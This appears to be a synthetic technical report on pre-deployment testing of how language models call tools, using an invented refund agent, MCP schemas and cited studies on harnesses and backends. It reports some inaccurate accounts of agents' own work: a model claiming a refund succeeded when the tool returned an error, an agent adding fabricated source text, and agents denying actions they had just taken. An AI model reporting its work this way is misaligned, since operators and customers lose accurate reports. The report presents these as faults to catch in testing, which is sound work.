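# How different language models act on the same tool instructions, and how to test for it before deployment

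## How a language model calls a tool

A language model on its own produces text, so it can describe a refund but cannot issue one. To let a model act, developers connect it to tools, which are functions, such as a database lookup or a payment, that other software runs when the model calls them. Developers commonly call a model an agent when it works through a task by calling tools, reading the results and calling more tools. Chat models are commonly trained to use tools, according to *Tool use*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models.

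Two models can receive the same tool instructions and the same request and still act differently. For example, one may pay immediately while the other checks an identity first, or one may enter 40 in a field where the other enters 4000. A model may also report a result that no tool returned. Some of these faults also occur in conventional programs, where breaking the rules for using another program is called API misuse. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) lists incorrect call order and invalid parameters among its forms. But a conventional program makes its calls in the order its programmer wrote, whereas in tool use a language model makes the calls, "choosing which function to call based on the conversation" (Anthropic, *How tool use works*). A developer who changes the model therefore also changes the part of the system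 that decides which calls to make.

### An invented refund agent

This report uses the following invented example throughout. An online shop runs an agent that handles lost parcels. The agent has four tools: `verify_identity` checks a customer's details against the account, `look_up_order` returns an order's total and delivery status, `issue_refund` pays money back, and `send_notice` emails the customer. The shop's one firm rule is that the agent must verify the customer's identity before it refunds anything. A rule that one call must come before or after another is called an order constraint.

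For each tool the developer writes a tool description, which is the text that tells the model what the tool does and when to use it, and a schema, which is the formal list of the tool's parameters with their names, types and allowed values. For `issue_refund` the two look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refunds an order. Verify the customer's identity first.",
  "inputSchema": {
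    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount":   { "type": "integer" }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"]
  }
}
```

The definition is valid, but it doesn't state a unit for `amount`, which is an integer. The shop's payment service counts in cents, so a refund of forty euros needs the value 4000, but a model that takes the field to mean euros will write 40, which is also a valid integer. (An order of €42.50 would give a hint, since 42.5 is not an integer.) The model cannot check the payment code because, as Anthropic explains, it receives only the schema and whatever the tool returns. The order constraint is no firmer, since it is only a sentence in the description.

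### The loop, step by step

A language model calls a tool by writing a request, which other software carries out. The backend, the service that runs the model, converts the model's text into tool calls and passes them to the harness. The harness builds the model's prompt, runs the tool calls and returns the results.

Suppose a customer gives an account number and a postcode, writes that parcel A1043 never arrived, and asks for a refund. The harness sends the backend this message with the shop's general instructions and the four tool definitions, and the backend combines them into one long text. Anthropic's *Define tools* outlines this text for Claude models: a sentence announcing that tools are available, formatting instructions, the definitions, and then the developer's own instructions. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes a similar process, in which the definitions go into the system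 message "in a syntax the model has been trained on".

That syntax is private for most commercial models, but OpenAI (2025) published the whole format, called harmony, for its open-weight gpt-oss models. The format shows how much the model's input can differ from what the developer typed. Before the model receives a tool's schema, software rewrites it as a type declaration resembling the programming language TypeScript, with the descriptions as comments above the fields.

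The model then generates text, and since its training included many examples of the format, it may at some point write a passage that the backend recognises as a call. In harmony, the passage names the tool as its recipient, usually labels what follows as JSON (a common notation for structured data), gives the arguments, and ends with a special marker at which generation stops. In *Better Models*, the programmer Ronacher (2026) describes this arrangement as rather crude, because the call is part of the same stream of text as everything else and, unless something constrains the output, the model is only following a convention it has learned.

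A parser in the backend has to find the call in that stream. *Tool Calling*, the manual for the open-source backend vLLM, lists more than twenty parsers because model families write their calls in different formats, such as JSON, text between XML-like tags, or a line of Python. The manual also warns that when the model is free to choose whether to call a tool, the arguments may be malformed or not match the schema. Constrained decoding prevents this by blocking any text that would break the schema, but it guarantees only a call that software can parse, "not a high-quality one". For example, a call that refunds 40 cents by mistake can still parse. Backends can also introduce errors when they prepare the prompt. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* warns that tool calling gets worse when a provider does not convert prompts into the harmony format correctly.

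When the harness receives a call, it checks the arguments, runs the function and adds the result to the conversation. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains that each call has an identifier, a tool name and an input, and that the identifier links the result to the call. The harness then sends a new request with the original messages, the call and the result, and the model writes either another call or an answer. Anthropic describes this as a `while` loop in which the harness runs the tool and continues as long as the model stops to use one. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer, refuses or reaches a length limit, and the harness has to tell these cases apart.

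The trace is the ordered record of the agent's tool calls, their arguments and their results. A correct trace for the lost parcel follows.

| Step | Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `verify_identity` | customer_id: "C552", postcode: "1071" | verified: true |
| 2 | `look_up_order` | order_id: "A1043" | total: "40.00 EUR", status: "lost" |
| 3 | `issue_refund` | order_id: "A1043", amount: 4000 | status: "paid" |
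| 4 | `send_notice` | customer_id: "C552", text: "We have refunded €40.00." | sent: true |

After step 4, the model writes a short reply to the customer. In total, it generates text five times, once for each call and once for the reply, and each time it could have written something else. At step 3, given the definition above, it guessed the unit correctly.

### What the Model Context Protocol settles

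A shop with one harness and four functions can connect them by hand. This becomes a burden with many applications and many services, and in 2024 Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to connect them (Granados, 2026). MCP is an open standard that lets a server offer its tools, with descriptions and schemas, to any AI application. The application, which MCP calls the host, acts as the harness and keeps one client for each server it uses.

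A client sends `tools/list` to get a server's tools, which the server returns in the form shown above for `issue_refund`. To call a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments, for instance `{"name": "issue_refund", "arguments": {"order_id": "A1043", "amount": 4000}}`, and receives the result. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the current specification, also defines how servers report failures. An unknown tool or a malformed request produces a protocol error. A failure inside the tool, such as a date in the wrong format, produces an ordinary result with an error flag and an explanation, which the client should pass to the model so the model can correct the call. A call that refunds 40 cents by mistake is still valid, so it produces neither kind of error.

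The July 2026 version removed sessions from the protocol, so a server can no longer rely on the connection to link one call to the next. If a server needs that link, one of its tools must return an identifier for the model to copy into later calls. In the specification's example, the model copies a shopping cart's `basket_id` from the result of the call that creates the cart into the call that adds an item. `issue_refund` doesn't require any value that `verify_identity` returns, so a refund request looks the same whether or not the identity check came first.

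The MCP standard does not specify how a model reads the text. Its overview, Model Context Protocol (2026), says that MCP "does not dictate how AI applications use LLMs or manage the provided context". A tool definition has fields for a name, a display title, a description, icons, the inputs, the outputs and optional notes on behaviour. It has no field for the order of calls or the unit of a number. The developer has to state both in prose, so their effect depends on how the model reads it.

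Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* points out that a server presents the same set of tools to everyone, while models respond quite differently to common ways of writing a prompt. The July version of MCP has changed this only a little. Requests now normally name the client software, but the required fields do not include the model. A server may show different tools to callers with different permissions, but it must not vary the list from one connection to another. There also isn't always one wording that suits every model. OpenAI advises developers to add examples to their instructions where a model keeps failing, but notes that examples may hurt the performance of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A server used by both kinds of model therefore has to choose whether to include examples.

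### Where two models can part

Given the same text, two models can part at six points in the loop.

1. Whether to call a tool at all. By default this is up to the model. If a customer asks whether a lost parcel qualifies for a refund, one model looks up the order and another answers from what shops generally do. A harness can force a call on some models, but several of Anthropic's current ones, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 among them, return an error when it tries.

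2. Which tool to call. A customer asks for confirmation that a refund is on its way. One model calls `look_up_order` to find out, and another goes straight to `send_notice`.

3. Which arguments to send. The 40 and the 4000 are the obvious case. A model might also refund a sum that the customer named in place of the order's total.

4. In what order to make the calls. Besides refunding first and verifying afterwards, a model can do both at once, since OpenAI's models may make several calls in a single turn unless the developer switches this off. A model that requests `verify_identity` and `issue_refund` in the same turn has written the refund before any answer to the check exists.

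5. What to do with a result. Suppose `issue_refund` returns an error. One model tries again, one tells the customer that something went wrong, and one writes that the money is on its way. That last reply is a fabricated output: information presented as a tool's result that no tool returned.

6. When to stop. One model ends after the refund and never sends the notice. Another sends it, looks up the order again to make sure, finds the total unchanged and refunds a second time.

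A difference at one of these points affects the later ones, because the two models get different results back and no longer read the same text. If one model has received "verified: true" and the other has skipped the check, their next calls are based on different information, and a tester who compares the two traces line by line will count one divergence several times. The earliest difference between the traces is usually the one to examine. One model can also produce different traces when it repeats the same task, so a single pair of traces does not establish a difference between two models.

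### Actions that cannot be undone

Some tool calls don't change anything. If a model looks up an order twice, or looks it up before verifying the customer but doesn't reveal the details, the shop loses only a little time. If the lookup goes wrong, the model reads the bad result and can correct itself on the next turn. But if it calls `issue_refund` for an impostor, finding no match with `verify_identity` afterwards won't bring the money back. Retries can also lose money. If a payment succeeds but its confirmation is lost, a model that sensibly tries again pays twice.

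Mistakes in the order of calls are also easy to miss. Suppose a model makes the same four calls as the correct trace, with the same arguments, but issues the refund first and verifies the customer's identity last. For an honest customer, the end state is still forty euros paid, one notice sent and identity confirmed, so a tester who looks only at the outcome will pass this model as well as the correct one. The wrong order loses money only when the customer is an impostor, so a useful test has to check the order of calls in the trace and include customers who fail the identity check.

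MCP's specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and that applications ask for confirmation before sensitive operations. A server can also interrupt a call to ask the user a question, and since the July version it can do this without holding a connection open. In the release announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026), Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, gives the example of a query that would delete data. Confirmation helps only as far as the person can see what is wrong. An employee who is asked to approve a refund and sees only the order number, A1043, and the amount, 4000, cannot tell whether anyone has verified the customer.

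## Making the inputs identical before comparing models

The shop's MCP server sends the same definition of `issue_refund` to every application that requests it. A harness may then rewrite the definition to suit a provider's rules, and a backend turns it into part of a prompt before the model reads it. The model's reply passes through more software on its way back. If this software treats two models differently, a tester can mistake a software fault for a difference between the models.

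The basic precaution is to save, for every model call, the request as it leaves the harness and the reply before anything parses or repairs it. A tester who runs an open-weight model can also save the final prompt the model receives. For most commercial models, the outgoing request is the closest available record of that prompt.

### Schema translation

Providers do not all accept the same schemas. OpenAI's strict mode, a form of constrained decoding, works only if the schema marks every property as required and forbids undeclared properties. OpenAI tells developers to make a parameter optional by allowing its value to be null. Google's Gemini models accept only part of a common schema format and restrict parameter types further, as Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*.

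Suppose the shop adds an optional `reason` field to `issue_refund`. In the MCP definition, the field simply stays off the list of required properties. For strict mode, the harness has to send this instead:

```json
"properties": {
  "order_id": { "type": "string" },
  "amount":   { "type": "integer" },
  "reason":   { "type": ["string", "null"] }
},
"required": ["order_id", "amount", "reason"],
"additionalProperties": false
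```

A model that receives the original can leave out `reason`, while a model that receives the translation must write either a reason or null in every call. When one model omits the field and the other writes `reason: null`, a test that compares arguments literally will report a difference. The translation might also change what the model does, because a model that must fill in the field may invent a reason.

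Sometimes a translation makes the correct tool call impossible. In a *Bug Report* on OpenAI's forum, a developer expected GPT-5.1 to call a search tool with a filter for the brand NorthPeak, but the model sent null or an empty filter. The schema, which a software library had generated, declared no properties for the filter and forbade undeclared ones, so null and an empty object were the only valid values, though the developer blamed the model in the report's title for ignoring context.

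The simplest remedy is to write one schema that satisfies the strictest provider in the test and send it to every model. Where that isn't possible, the tester should save each translated schema and the version of the library that produced it. Microsoft notes that some clients, such as Claude Code, also add a prefix to each tool name to prevent clashes between servers, so a tester may have to remove prefixes before comparing traces.

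### Prompt template and parser

The backend builds the prompt from a template, which also inserts the markers the model learned in training. A small template fault can disable most tool calls. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports a test of 4,000 requests on Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls, while the same model on vLLM (version 0.11.0, in late 2025) produced 218.

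Most of the loss occurred because the prompt didn't end with the marker that opens the model's turn. Without it, the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering. For security, vLLM passed on only the settings that the model's template code named explicitly, so it dropped the setting that adds the marker. vLLM also converted empty messages into lists, and the template printed the code for those lists into the prompt. Finally, the parser accepted only identifiers such as `functions.search:2`, so when the model wrote `search:2`, the parser failed and discarded the call.

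In a trace, a missing marker or a discarded call looks as if the model did not call a tool. The author found the main fault by applying the template separately and sending the resulting text to the model, after which most of the failures disappeared. A tester can do the same with any open-weight model whose backend accepts raw text. After the repairs, vLLM produced about 1,000 valid calls, but roughly a quarter of all calls still failed validation. The author found that the model sometimes called tools that appeared earlier in the conversation but were not available in the current request. Moonshot's service prevents this with constrained decoding.

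For each model, then, the tester should use the publisher's current template with the matching parser, and record the version of both.

### One model, many hosts

Companies that host open-weight models choose their own templates, parsers and decoding methods, so the same model can behave differently on different hosts. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* measures these differences for Kimi K2. It sends the same 4,000 requests to each host and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service.

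The verifier reports two measures. Trigger similarity shows how far a host's copy calls tools on the same requests as Moonshot's copy. It is an F1 score, 2PR/(P + R). P is the share of the host's tool-calling responses for which Moonshot's service also called a tool, and R is the share of Moonshot's tool-calling responses that the host matched. Schema accuracy is the share of tool-calling responses that satisfy the schema. These are some of the results for the September 2025 version of Kimi K2, from a test on 15 November 2025:

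| Host | Trigger similarity | Responses with a tool call | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | reference | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | at least 80% | 1,453 | 100% |
| Together | at least 80% | 1,266 | 71.96% |
| Groq | 69.52% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.60% | 644 | 84.47% |

Trigger similarity would not reach 100% even for a perfect copy, because the model's output varies from run to run. Moonshot averaged 84% when it repeatedly tested its own service, and it accepts anything above 80%. Groq's copy scored below 80% although every call it made was valid, so a tester who checked only the schema would have missed the difference. Together's copy called tools at about the right times, but more than a quarter of its calls broke the schema. The hosts may have fixed these faults since the tests a year ago, but the results show how much two copies of one model can differ.

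Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, propose defining a hosted model by its name, provider, protocol and time of measurement, among other things. They warn that an API may nominally support a feature but still reject a parameter or return fields in an unstable format. A tester should therefore record the host and date of every run. If a service routes requests among several hosts, the tester should also select a single host, because otherwise two runs of "the same model" may come from different backends.

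### Repairs, sampling and reasoning

Suppose a model writes the refund amount as the text "4000" instead of the number 4000. One harness converts the value and issues the refund, another returns an error so the model can try again, and a third ends the run. The model's first output is the same each time, but the trace shows one call, two calls or none. Zhu and colleagues recommend using the same parsing, repair and retry rules for every model in a comparison. They also advise logging refusals by a provider's content filter separately, because a filter can block a request before the model generates anything. A high repair count for one model is worth reporting even if all its final calls are valid.

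Sampling settings control how the backend picks each token, which is a word or part of a word. At temperature 0 the backend always picks the most likely token, and higher temperatures give less likely tokens a better chance. Top-p limits the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a given total. If these settings differ between models, one model's traces may vary more between runs.

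Using the same sampling settings for every model isn't always right, or even possible. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many reports of odd scores for Kimi K2 Thinking came from wrong settings, and the company's service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model reasons. A tester can use each publisher's recommended settings or one common set, but has to state which.

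Setting the temperature to 0 does not ensure that two backends produce the same output either. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five open-weight models at temperature 0 on five backends and a reference program, applying the prompt templates outside the backends so that the prompts were identical. Small differences in arithmetic can still reverse the order of two tokens with nearly equal probabilities, and after one different token the rest of the text can differ too. On a set of maths problems, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B scored 78.47% with the reference program and 61.87% with the backend Ollama. Most gaps were much smaller, and for Qwen3 30B on the same problems the largest was 0.09 points. The study did not test tool calls, but in an agent one different token can also change a call.

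The reasoning setting can matter more than the choice of model. Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, tested agents that look up values in the datasheets of electronic components. Qwen3.6-27B got 23, 19 and 15 of 25 values right in three repeats with reasoning on, and 25, 24 and 24 with it off. They attribute the instability to a known problem between vLLM and the model's reasoning mode, which made some turns end without the call that submits the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 got all 25 right every time, so a tester who left reasoning on would have seen a large gap between Qwen and the other two models, most of it caused by the backend.

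Reasoning settings are also hard to match across providers. In the same study, Claude and GPT-5.1 ran at "medium" effort, while the Qwen backend offered only on and off. The tester should record the setting and confirm that the harness sends the model's earlier reasoning back along with the tool results. OpenAI requires this for reasoning models, and Moonshot's service checks for it. The harness may also need changes to support a model's API. For example, GPT-6 Astra supports tool calling only through OpenAI's newer Responses API, so a harness that uses the older one can't test that model until it is updated.

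### Failures that return no error

Ye and Lin's August 2026 study records how these faults appear in practice. They gave every model the same harness logic, tools, prompts and turn limit. They did not require every model to use the same connection, because they found that a single message format distorted the models it wasn't designed for. They met six failures while connecting models through one gateway, software that passes requests on to several providers. Some failures affected the agent, and others affected a simpler baseline that sent the whole datasheet in one request.

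| Model and setup | What went wrong | Visible at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, baseline | the gateway garbled the PDF and the provider rejected it | yes |
| GPT-5.1, agent | the gateway discarded the model's reasoning | no |
| Qwen, baseline | the backend could not read PDFs | yes |
| Qwen, agent | constrained output blocked every tool call | no |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B, agent | the markers that the parser needed were missing | yes |
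| Llama-3.3-70B, agent | the harness could not interpret the replies | yes |

The blocked tool calls are the most instructive case. To get a structured final answer, the harness sent each model a schema for its output. On Anthropic's models the schema applied only to the last turn, so the model could call tools first. On vLLM it applied from the first token, so the model could not begin a tool call. The Qwen model therefore filled in the answer without opening the datasheet and added fabricated source text. The answer fitted the schema and the values were correct, so the ordinary check passed it. The values may have come from training data or from the prompt, which a later review found had leaked the expected answers. In a shop's system, the same fault could produce a correctly formatted report of a refund that the agent never issued.

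The problem was visible only in the trace, which contained no tool calls. Ye and Lin removed the output schema and had the model submit its answer through a tool instead. They also wrote a simple detector that flags a correct answer if the agent never navigated the datasheet, or if it neither ran a search nor extracted a table. The detector flagged none of 207 ordinary runs with correct answers and caught all 50 planted faults. It was certain to catch these, because Ye and Lin planted them by removing the tools that the detector looks for. It would not flag an agent that used those tools on the wrong document.

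Another failure appeared partway through the study, when the host of Qwen3.6-27B changed its backend to improve reliability. Tool calling stopped working with large schemas, including the study's own 3.7-kilobyte schema, and the model repeated one token until it reached the output limit. Small schemas still worked, and even the failed responses returned a success code, so a tester who tried only a small sample tool would not notice the fault. Because a host can change its backend, results from different days may not be comparable even if the tester has changed nothing.

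### How much the harness matters

The harness also controls what instructions the model gets, how much of the conversation it receives and whether anything checks its tool calls. If one harness drops old messages and another keeps them, the model in the first harness may verify the customer twice only because it no longer has the result of the first check.

*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) measured such effects in a simulated bank. Four open-weight models each handled 156 cases in each of five harnesses, for a total of 3,120 episodes. The pipeline harness ran all lookups in advance and had the model return a list of actions and a message. The tool loop put the bank's manual in the model's prompt and let it make one call at a time. The other three harnesses modified the tool loop: one made the model search for the relevant rules, one added eighty harmless entries of customer history,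 and one had a second copy of the model review every message and every call that would change something.

Huyut scored the executed calls and the messages with fixed rules. A case counted as correct if the agent did everything the manual required and nothing forbidden.

| Harness | gemma-4-31b | qwen3.8-flash-next | deepseek-v4.1-flash | deepseek-v4-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 93.6% | 91.7% | 88.5% | 88.5% |
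| Tool loop | 92.3% | 89.7% | 88.5% | 84.6% |
| Search | 89.7% | 82.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Long history | 91.7% | 88.5% | 87.8% | 85.9% |
| Reviewer | 92.3% | 93.6% | 89.7% | 92.9% |
| Gap between best and worst (points) | 3.8 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 8.3 |

qwen3.8-flash-next ranked first with the reviewer and last when it had to search for the rules. For two of the four models, changing the harness moved the score by more than 7.7 points, the largest gap between models in any one harness. The evidence that harnesses affect models differently is not conclusive, though. A test gave p = 0.07, so if every model responded to the harnesses the same way, differences this uneven would still appear about 7% of the time. The scores of neighbouring models also overlap within their margins of error.

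Some faults did not depend on the harness. The models almost never broke rules about the order of steps, but they often miscounted days, for example when a customer wanted to withdraw from a loan after the 14-day limit. The reviewer did not help with that limit, presumably because it made the same mistake as the agent. All four models were moderately sized and ran with reasoning off, so stronger models might do better.

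The study also shows why testers should compare traces rather than messages. Of the 287 episodes with a violation, 26.1% included a message denying the action the agent had just taken. Typically, the agent processed a late withdrawal and then told the customer it could not. Denials were most common in the pipeline, where the model wrote its list of actions before its message and sometimes corrected the date only in the message. Two language models identified the denials, and a human check of 100 episodes largely matched their labels. The exact share is uncertain because the customer's scripted reply was written as if the agent had refused, which may have prompted some denials.

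The earlier study *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and in three harnesses, and scored 60,112 answers. The harness explained 0.5% of the variance in the scores, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. But the harness figure is an average over all the models, so opposite effects can cancel out. On questions that measure sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, one harness lowered the safety score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. This harness split each question into parts and usually dropped the multiple-choice options before the model saw them, so the models were answering a different question from the one in the benchmark.

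The two studies' results are more similar than they appear from the headline numbers. In the bank, too, the average effect was small, at 4.8 points between the best and worst harness. Huyut's results are closer to the shop's problem because they concern actions rather than answers to questions, but they cover only four models. A developer can't use either study to predict how a particular model will respond to a particular harness, and so has to test that combination.

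### Comparing models or complete systems

Zhu and colleagues distinguish between comparing models in a shared setup and comparing complete systems. Making everything identical is the right goal only for the first. In a model comparison, the prompts, schemas, parser, harness and budget stay the same or match as closely as providers allow, and only the model changes. This supports claims such as "in this setup, model A made fewer errors than model B". In a system comparison, each model can have its own prompts, schemas and harness, while the tasks, scoring and resource limits stay the same. The result shows which system works better, but not how much of the difference is due to the model.

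Giving every model the same setup can still favor some models over others. *Natural Language Tools* (2025) compared ordinary JSON tool calls with natural-language calls across ten models. Average accuracy was 69.1% with JSON and 87.5% with natural language. Open-weight models gained 26.1 points and closed models 10.6, which narrowed the gap between them from 20.9 points to 5.4. Most of the closed models' apparent advantage therefore depended on the format. The models tested are now old, and current ones may handle JSON better, but any interface that suits one model more than another can cause the same problem.

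Existing agents are similarly biased toward the model they were built around. If the shop has spent a year adjusting its prompts to one model, testing a new model in the same harness partly measures how well it fits those prompts. A developer considering a replacement can run three configurations: the old model in the current harness, the new model in the same harness, and the new model in a harness adapted to it. Comparing the first two shows what would happen if the shop changed only the model, and the third shows what it could gain by adapting the harness too. The most important result for the deployment decision is the one from the exact system that will handle customers.

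### Checklist before the first comparison

1. Decide whether to compare models or complete systems, and list what may differ.
2. Save the schema that each model actually receives and compare it with the MCP definition.
3. Save the final prompt, or the outgoing request if the provider hides the prompt.
4. Log each raw reply, along with every repair, retry and filter refusal.
5. Record the host, the dates and the versions of the model, template, parser, backend and harness, together with the sampling and reasoning settings.
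6. Give every model the same starting data and the same mock tools, which are stand-ins that return prepared answers and change nothing.
7. Run a short trial with the full-sized schemas, on a task that no model can complete without a tool. If a model makes no call, inspect its prompt and raw reply before blaming the model.
8. Repeat the trial after the main test, and investigate the backend if the results have changed.

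## Testing which tool is chosen and how its parameters are filled

The simplest test of tool use is to give a model one request and examine the first call it makes. No tool results have come back yet, so if two models receive the same input, any difference between their calls comes from the models or from chance variation between runs. The shop doesn't need a working payment service for this test, because a script can compare the call with the expected one.

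### Building the test cases

The table shows a starting set of test conversations for the refund agent. Each conversation already contains a successful identity check and any order details the model needs, so a mistake in the order of steps can't hide a mistake in the choice of tool.

| Case | Setup and request | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Tool needed | "Has order A1043 arrived yet?" | call `look_up_order` |
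| No tool needed | "Thanks, that's all." | a short reply |
| Similar tools | add `issue_store_credit`; "I'd rather have a voucher." | call `issue_store_credit` |
| Missing tool | remove `issue_refund`; "Please refund A1043." | explain that it cannot issue refunds |
| Missing parameter | two lost orders; "Refund my order." | ask which order |
| Unstated unit | a lost order worth €42.50 | send 4250 as `amount` |
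| Optional parameter | add an optional `reason`; the customer gives none | omit it or send null |

The second row matters because a test that contains only tasks requiring a tool favours a model that always calls one, as Llama-3.1 models did in *ToolFailBench* (2026). Tasks that require a tool should be impossible to answer from memory. In *Help or Hurdle?* (2025), Song, Zhong and colleagues wrote 160 such prompts, about matters like today's weather or obscure small companies, and gave them to six commercial models with and without an explicit instruction to use an MCP tool. Each score is the share of prompts on which the model made a suitable call.

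| Model | No instruction | Explicit instruction | Explicit instruction, two turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4 | 0.10 | 0.11 | about 0.36 |
| Claude-4 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Mistral-3 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Llama-4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Song and colleagues conclude that most models need a "warm-up" turn before they use tools reliably. All six models are now old, and this conclusion doesn't fully explain two of the results. Qwen-2.5 called a tool on about half the prompts without being told to, but on only 6% when the prompt told it to. A tester who saw this should read the raw replies, since the wording of the instruction or a parser fault could be the cause. Llama-4's perfect score is also ambiguous, because every prompt required a tool.

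Similar tools are harder for models to tell apart. *LiveMCP-101* (Yin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that needed a forecast for ten o'clock the next morning. It called `get_weather`, which returned a general report, instead of the correct tool, `get_forecast`. In *Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools* (May 2026), a benchmark for robots and other embodied agents, the best models scored 0.74 at choosing among similar tools, and weaker open models scored as low as 0.45. Weaker models also often did worse when *LiveMCP-101* raised the number of MCP servers from 6 to 15, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus stayed about the same. The shop should therefore test with the full list of tools that the deployed agent will have, even if most of them are irrelevant to refunds.

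When two tools do the same job, neither choice is wrong. *BiasBusters* (2025) found that models choosing among interchangeable APIs favour particular ones, partly because of their position in the list. The models mostly shared these preferences, and larger models had weaker ones. To keep position from deciding the result, a tester can shuffle the list between runs and give both models the same order in each run.

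The answer key also has to accept every reasonable way of doing the task. *Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, November 2026) compared 27 current models in one harness with 27 tools. On tasks that both models in a pair had solved, models from the same company used more similar combinations of tools than models from different companies. A new model from another company may therefore use different tools and still do the job. The paper's benchmark checks whether each call produced a fact or result that the task needs, rather than requiring a fixed sequence of calls. On one task, GPT-6.1 Sol reached the answer in 3 steps and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 15, but only 2 of each model's steps produced new evidence.

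Tests for a missing tool or a missing parameter work best as pairs of tasks, one that the model should carry out and a second with a single change that should stop it. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 such pairs. A model gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. A script checks whether the tested model made a call that changes something, and a second language model judges whether the final message refuses or asks for clarification.

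The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 models stayed below 50%. The models tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The scores are averages over eight kinds of problem, and only two of those are missing parameters and missing tools. The models ran in four different harnesses, so the ranking partly reflects the harness. The scoring rule is the most useful part for the shop, because if the tester counted only correct refusals, a model that refused every refund would look safest.

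### Valid calls with the wrong meaning

Suppose that order A1043 cost €42.50, while `issue_refund` still expects cents without stating a unit. Here are three values a model might send as `amount`:

| Value sent | Validator | Payment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4250 | accepts | €42.50 | correct |
| 42.50 | rejects, not an integer | none | visible error |
| 42 | accepts | €0.42 | wrong payment |

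Only the third value causes a wrong payment, and `issue_refund` returns "paid", as it would for the correct amount. A model that treats the field as euros can produce either the second or the third value, but the validator rejects the second.

What happens after the rejection depends on the model and the harness. If the harness returns the error, one model may work out that the field is in cents and send 4250, while another may round to 42 and underpay. A harness that repairs calls might drop the decimals itself. Strict mode could turn a harmless rejection into a payment of 42 cents. It blocks the decimal point because the field must be an integer, so a model that was about to write 42.50 may end the number after "42". The tester should run this case with the strict-mode setting that the shop will use, and record every attempt as well as the final payment.

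Whether the validator catches an amount entered in euros also depends on the price. If a model enters a €40 order in euros, the value passes even when written as 40.00, because the current JSON Schema standard treats a number with only zeros after the decimal point as an integer. A test with only whole-euro prices would never trigger the validator, and a test with only prices like €42.50 would exaggerate how much protection the validator gives.

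A model can also pass the test just because it always converts money to cents, whatever the tool expects. A second mock tool that takes euros as a decimal number catches this, because sending 4250 would then overpay the customer by €4,207.50. Running each version with and without the unit in the description also helps explain why two models differ. Models that differ only when the unit is missing are guessing it differently, but if they still differ when it is stated, one of them isn't applying the description correctly.

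In 2025, Yin and colleagues tested 18 models on 101 tasks that need 5.4 tool calls on average. They sorted the failures of representative models into seven types, including syntactic errors, where an argument is malformed, and semantic errors, where an argument is well formed but doesn't fit the task. Semantic errors were the most common type and accounted for 16–25% of all tasks in the top models and more than 40% in weaker ones such as GPT-4.1-mini. Syntactic errors were negligible in the leading models but reached 48% in Llama-3.3-70B, possibly because it predates the widespread use of MCP.

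In one syntactic failure, a model sent the text "1" as a page number where the tool required the integer 1. The validator rejected the call, but the model continued as if the call had succeeded and sent "ID of the first movie" as the next argument. In a semantic failure, an agent had to identify a shop from a riddle about a retail chain that shares its name with a basketball arena. It chose Chase instead of Target, and its searches for "Chase Bank" were valid calls. The semantic category therefore includes reasoning mistakes made before the call, so these percentages don't measure how well models read a schema. Current models may make fewer errors of both kinds.

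Sometimes the server accepts a wrong value as well. *SilentProbe* (Ye and Dang, 2026) sent four requests to one commercial service that lists people by seniority and company size. The service returned a success code and no error for all four.

| Seniority | Company size | Results |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | omitted | 160,884 |

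The service uses the term `vp` and writes ranges with a comma. A model that wrote `vice_president` would get no matches, as if no such people existed. Writing a range with a hyphen is harder to notice as an error because the result looks plausible. It is the same result as when no size is given, which suggests that the service ignored the filter. As Ye and Dang explain, vendors often describe accepted values in a sentence instead of declaring them in the schema, so automated checks can't enforce them. A mock tool should respond to wrong values as the real service does, because returning a prepared success for any input hides these errors.

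### A checklist of parameter errors

Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, sorted parameter errors into five types by reading an agent's traces. Applied to `issue_refund` with the optional `reason` field, they look like this:

| Type | Example | Does a validator catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | leaves out `order_id`, or a reason the customer gave | only if the field is required |
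| Redundant information | adds a reason the customer never gave | no |
| Invented parameter name | adds `currency` | only if the schema forbids undeclared fields |
| Departure from the task | refunds a different order | no |
| Mismatch with the specification | sends "4250" as text, or 42 as cents | the first, but not the second |

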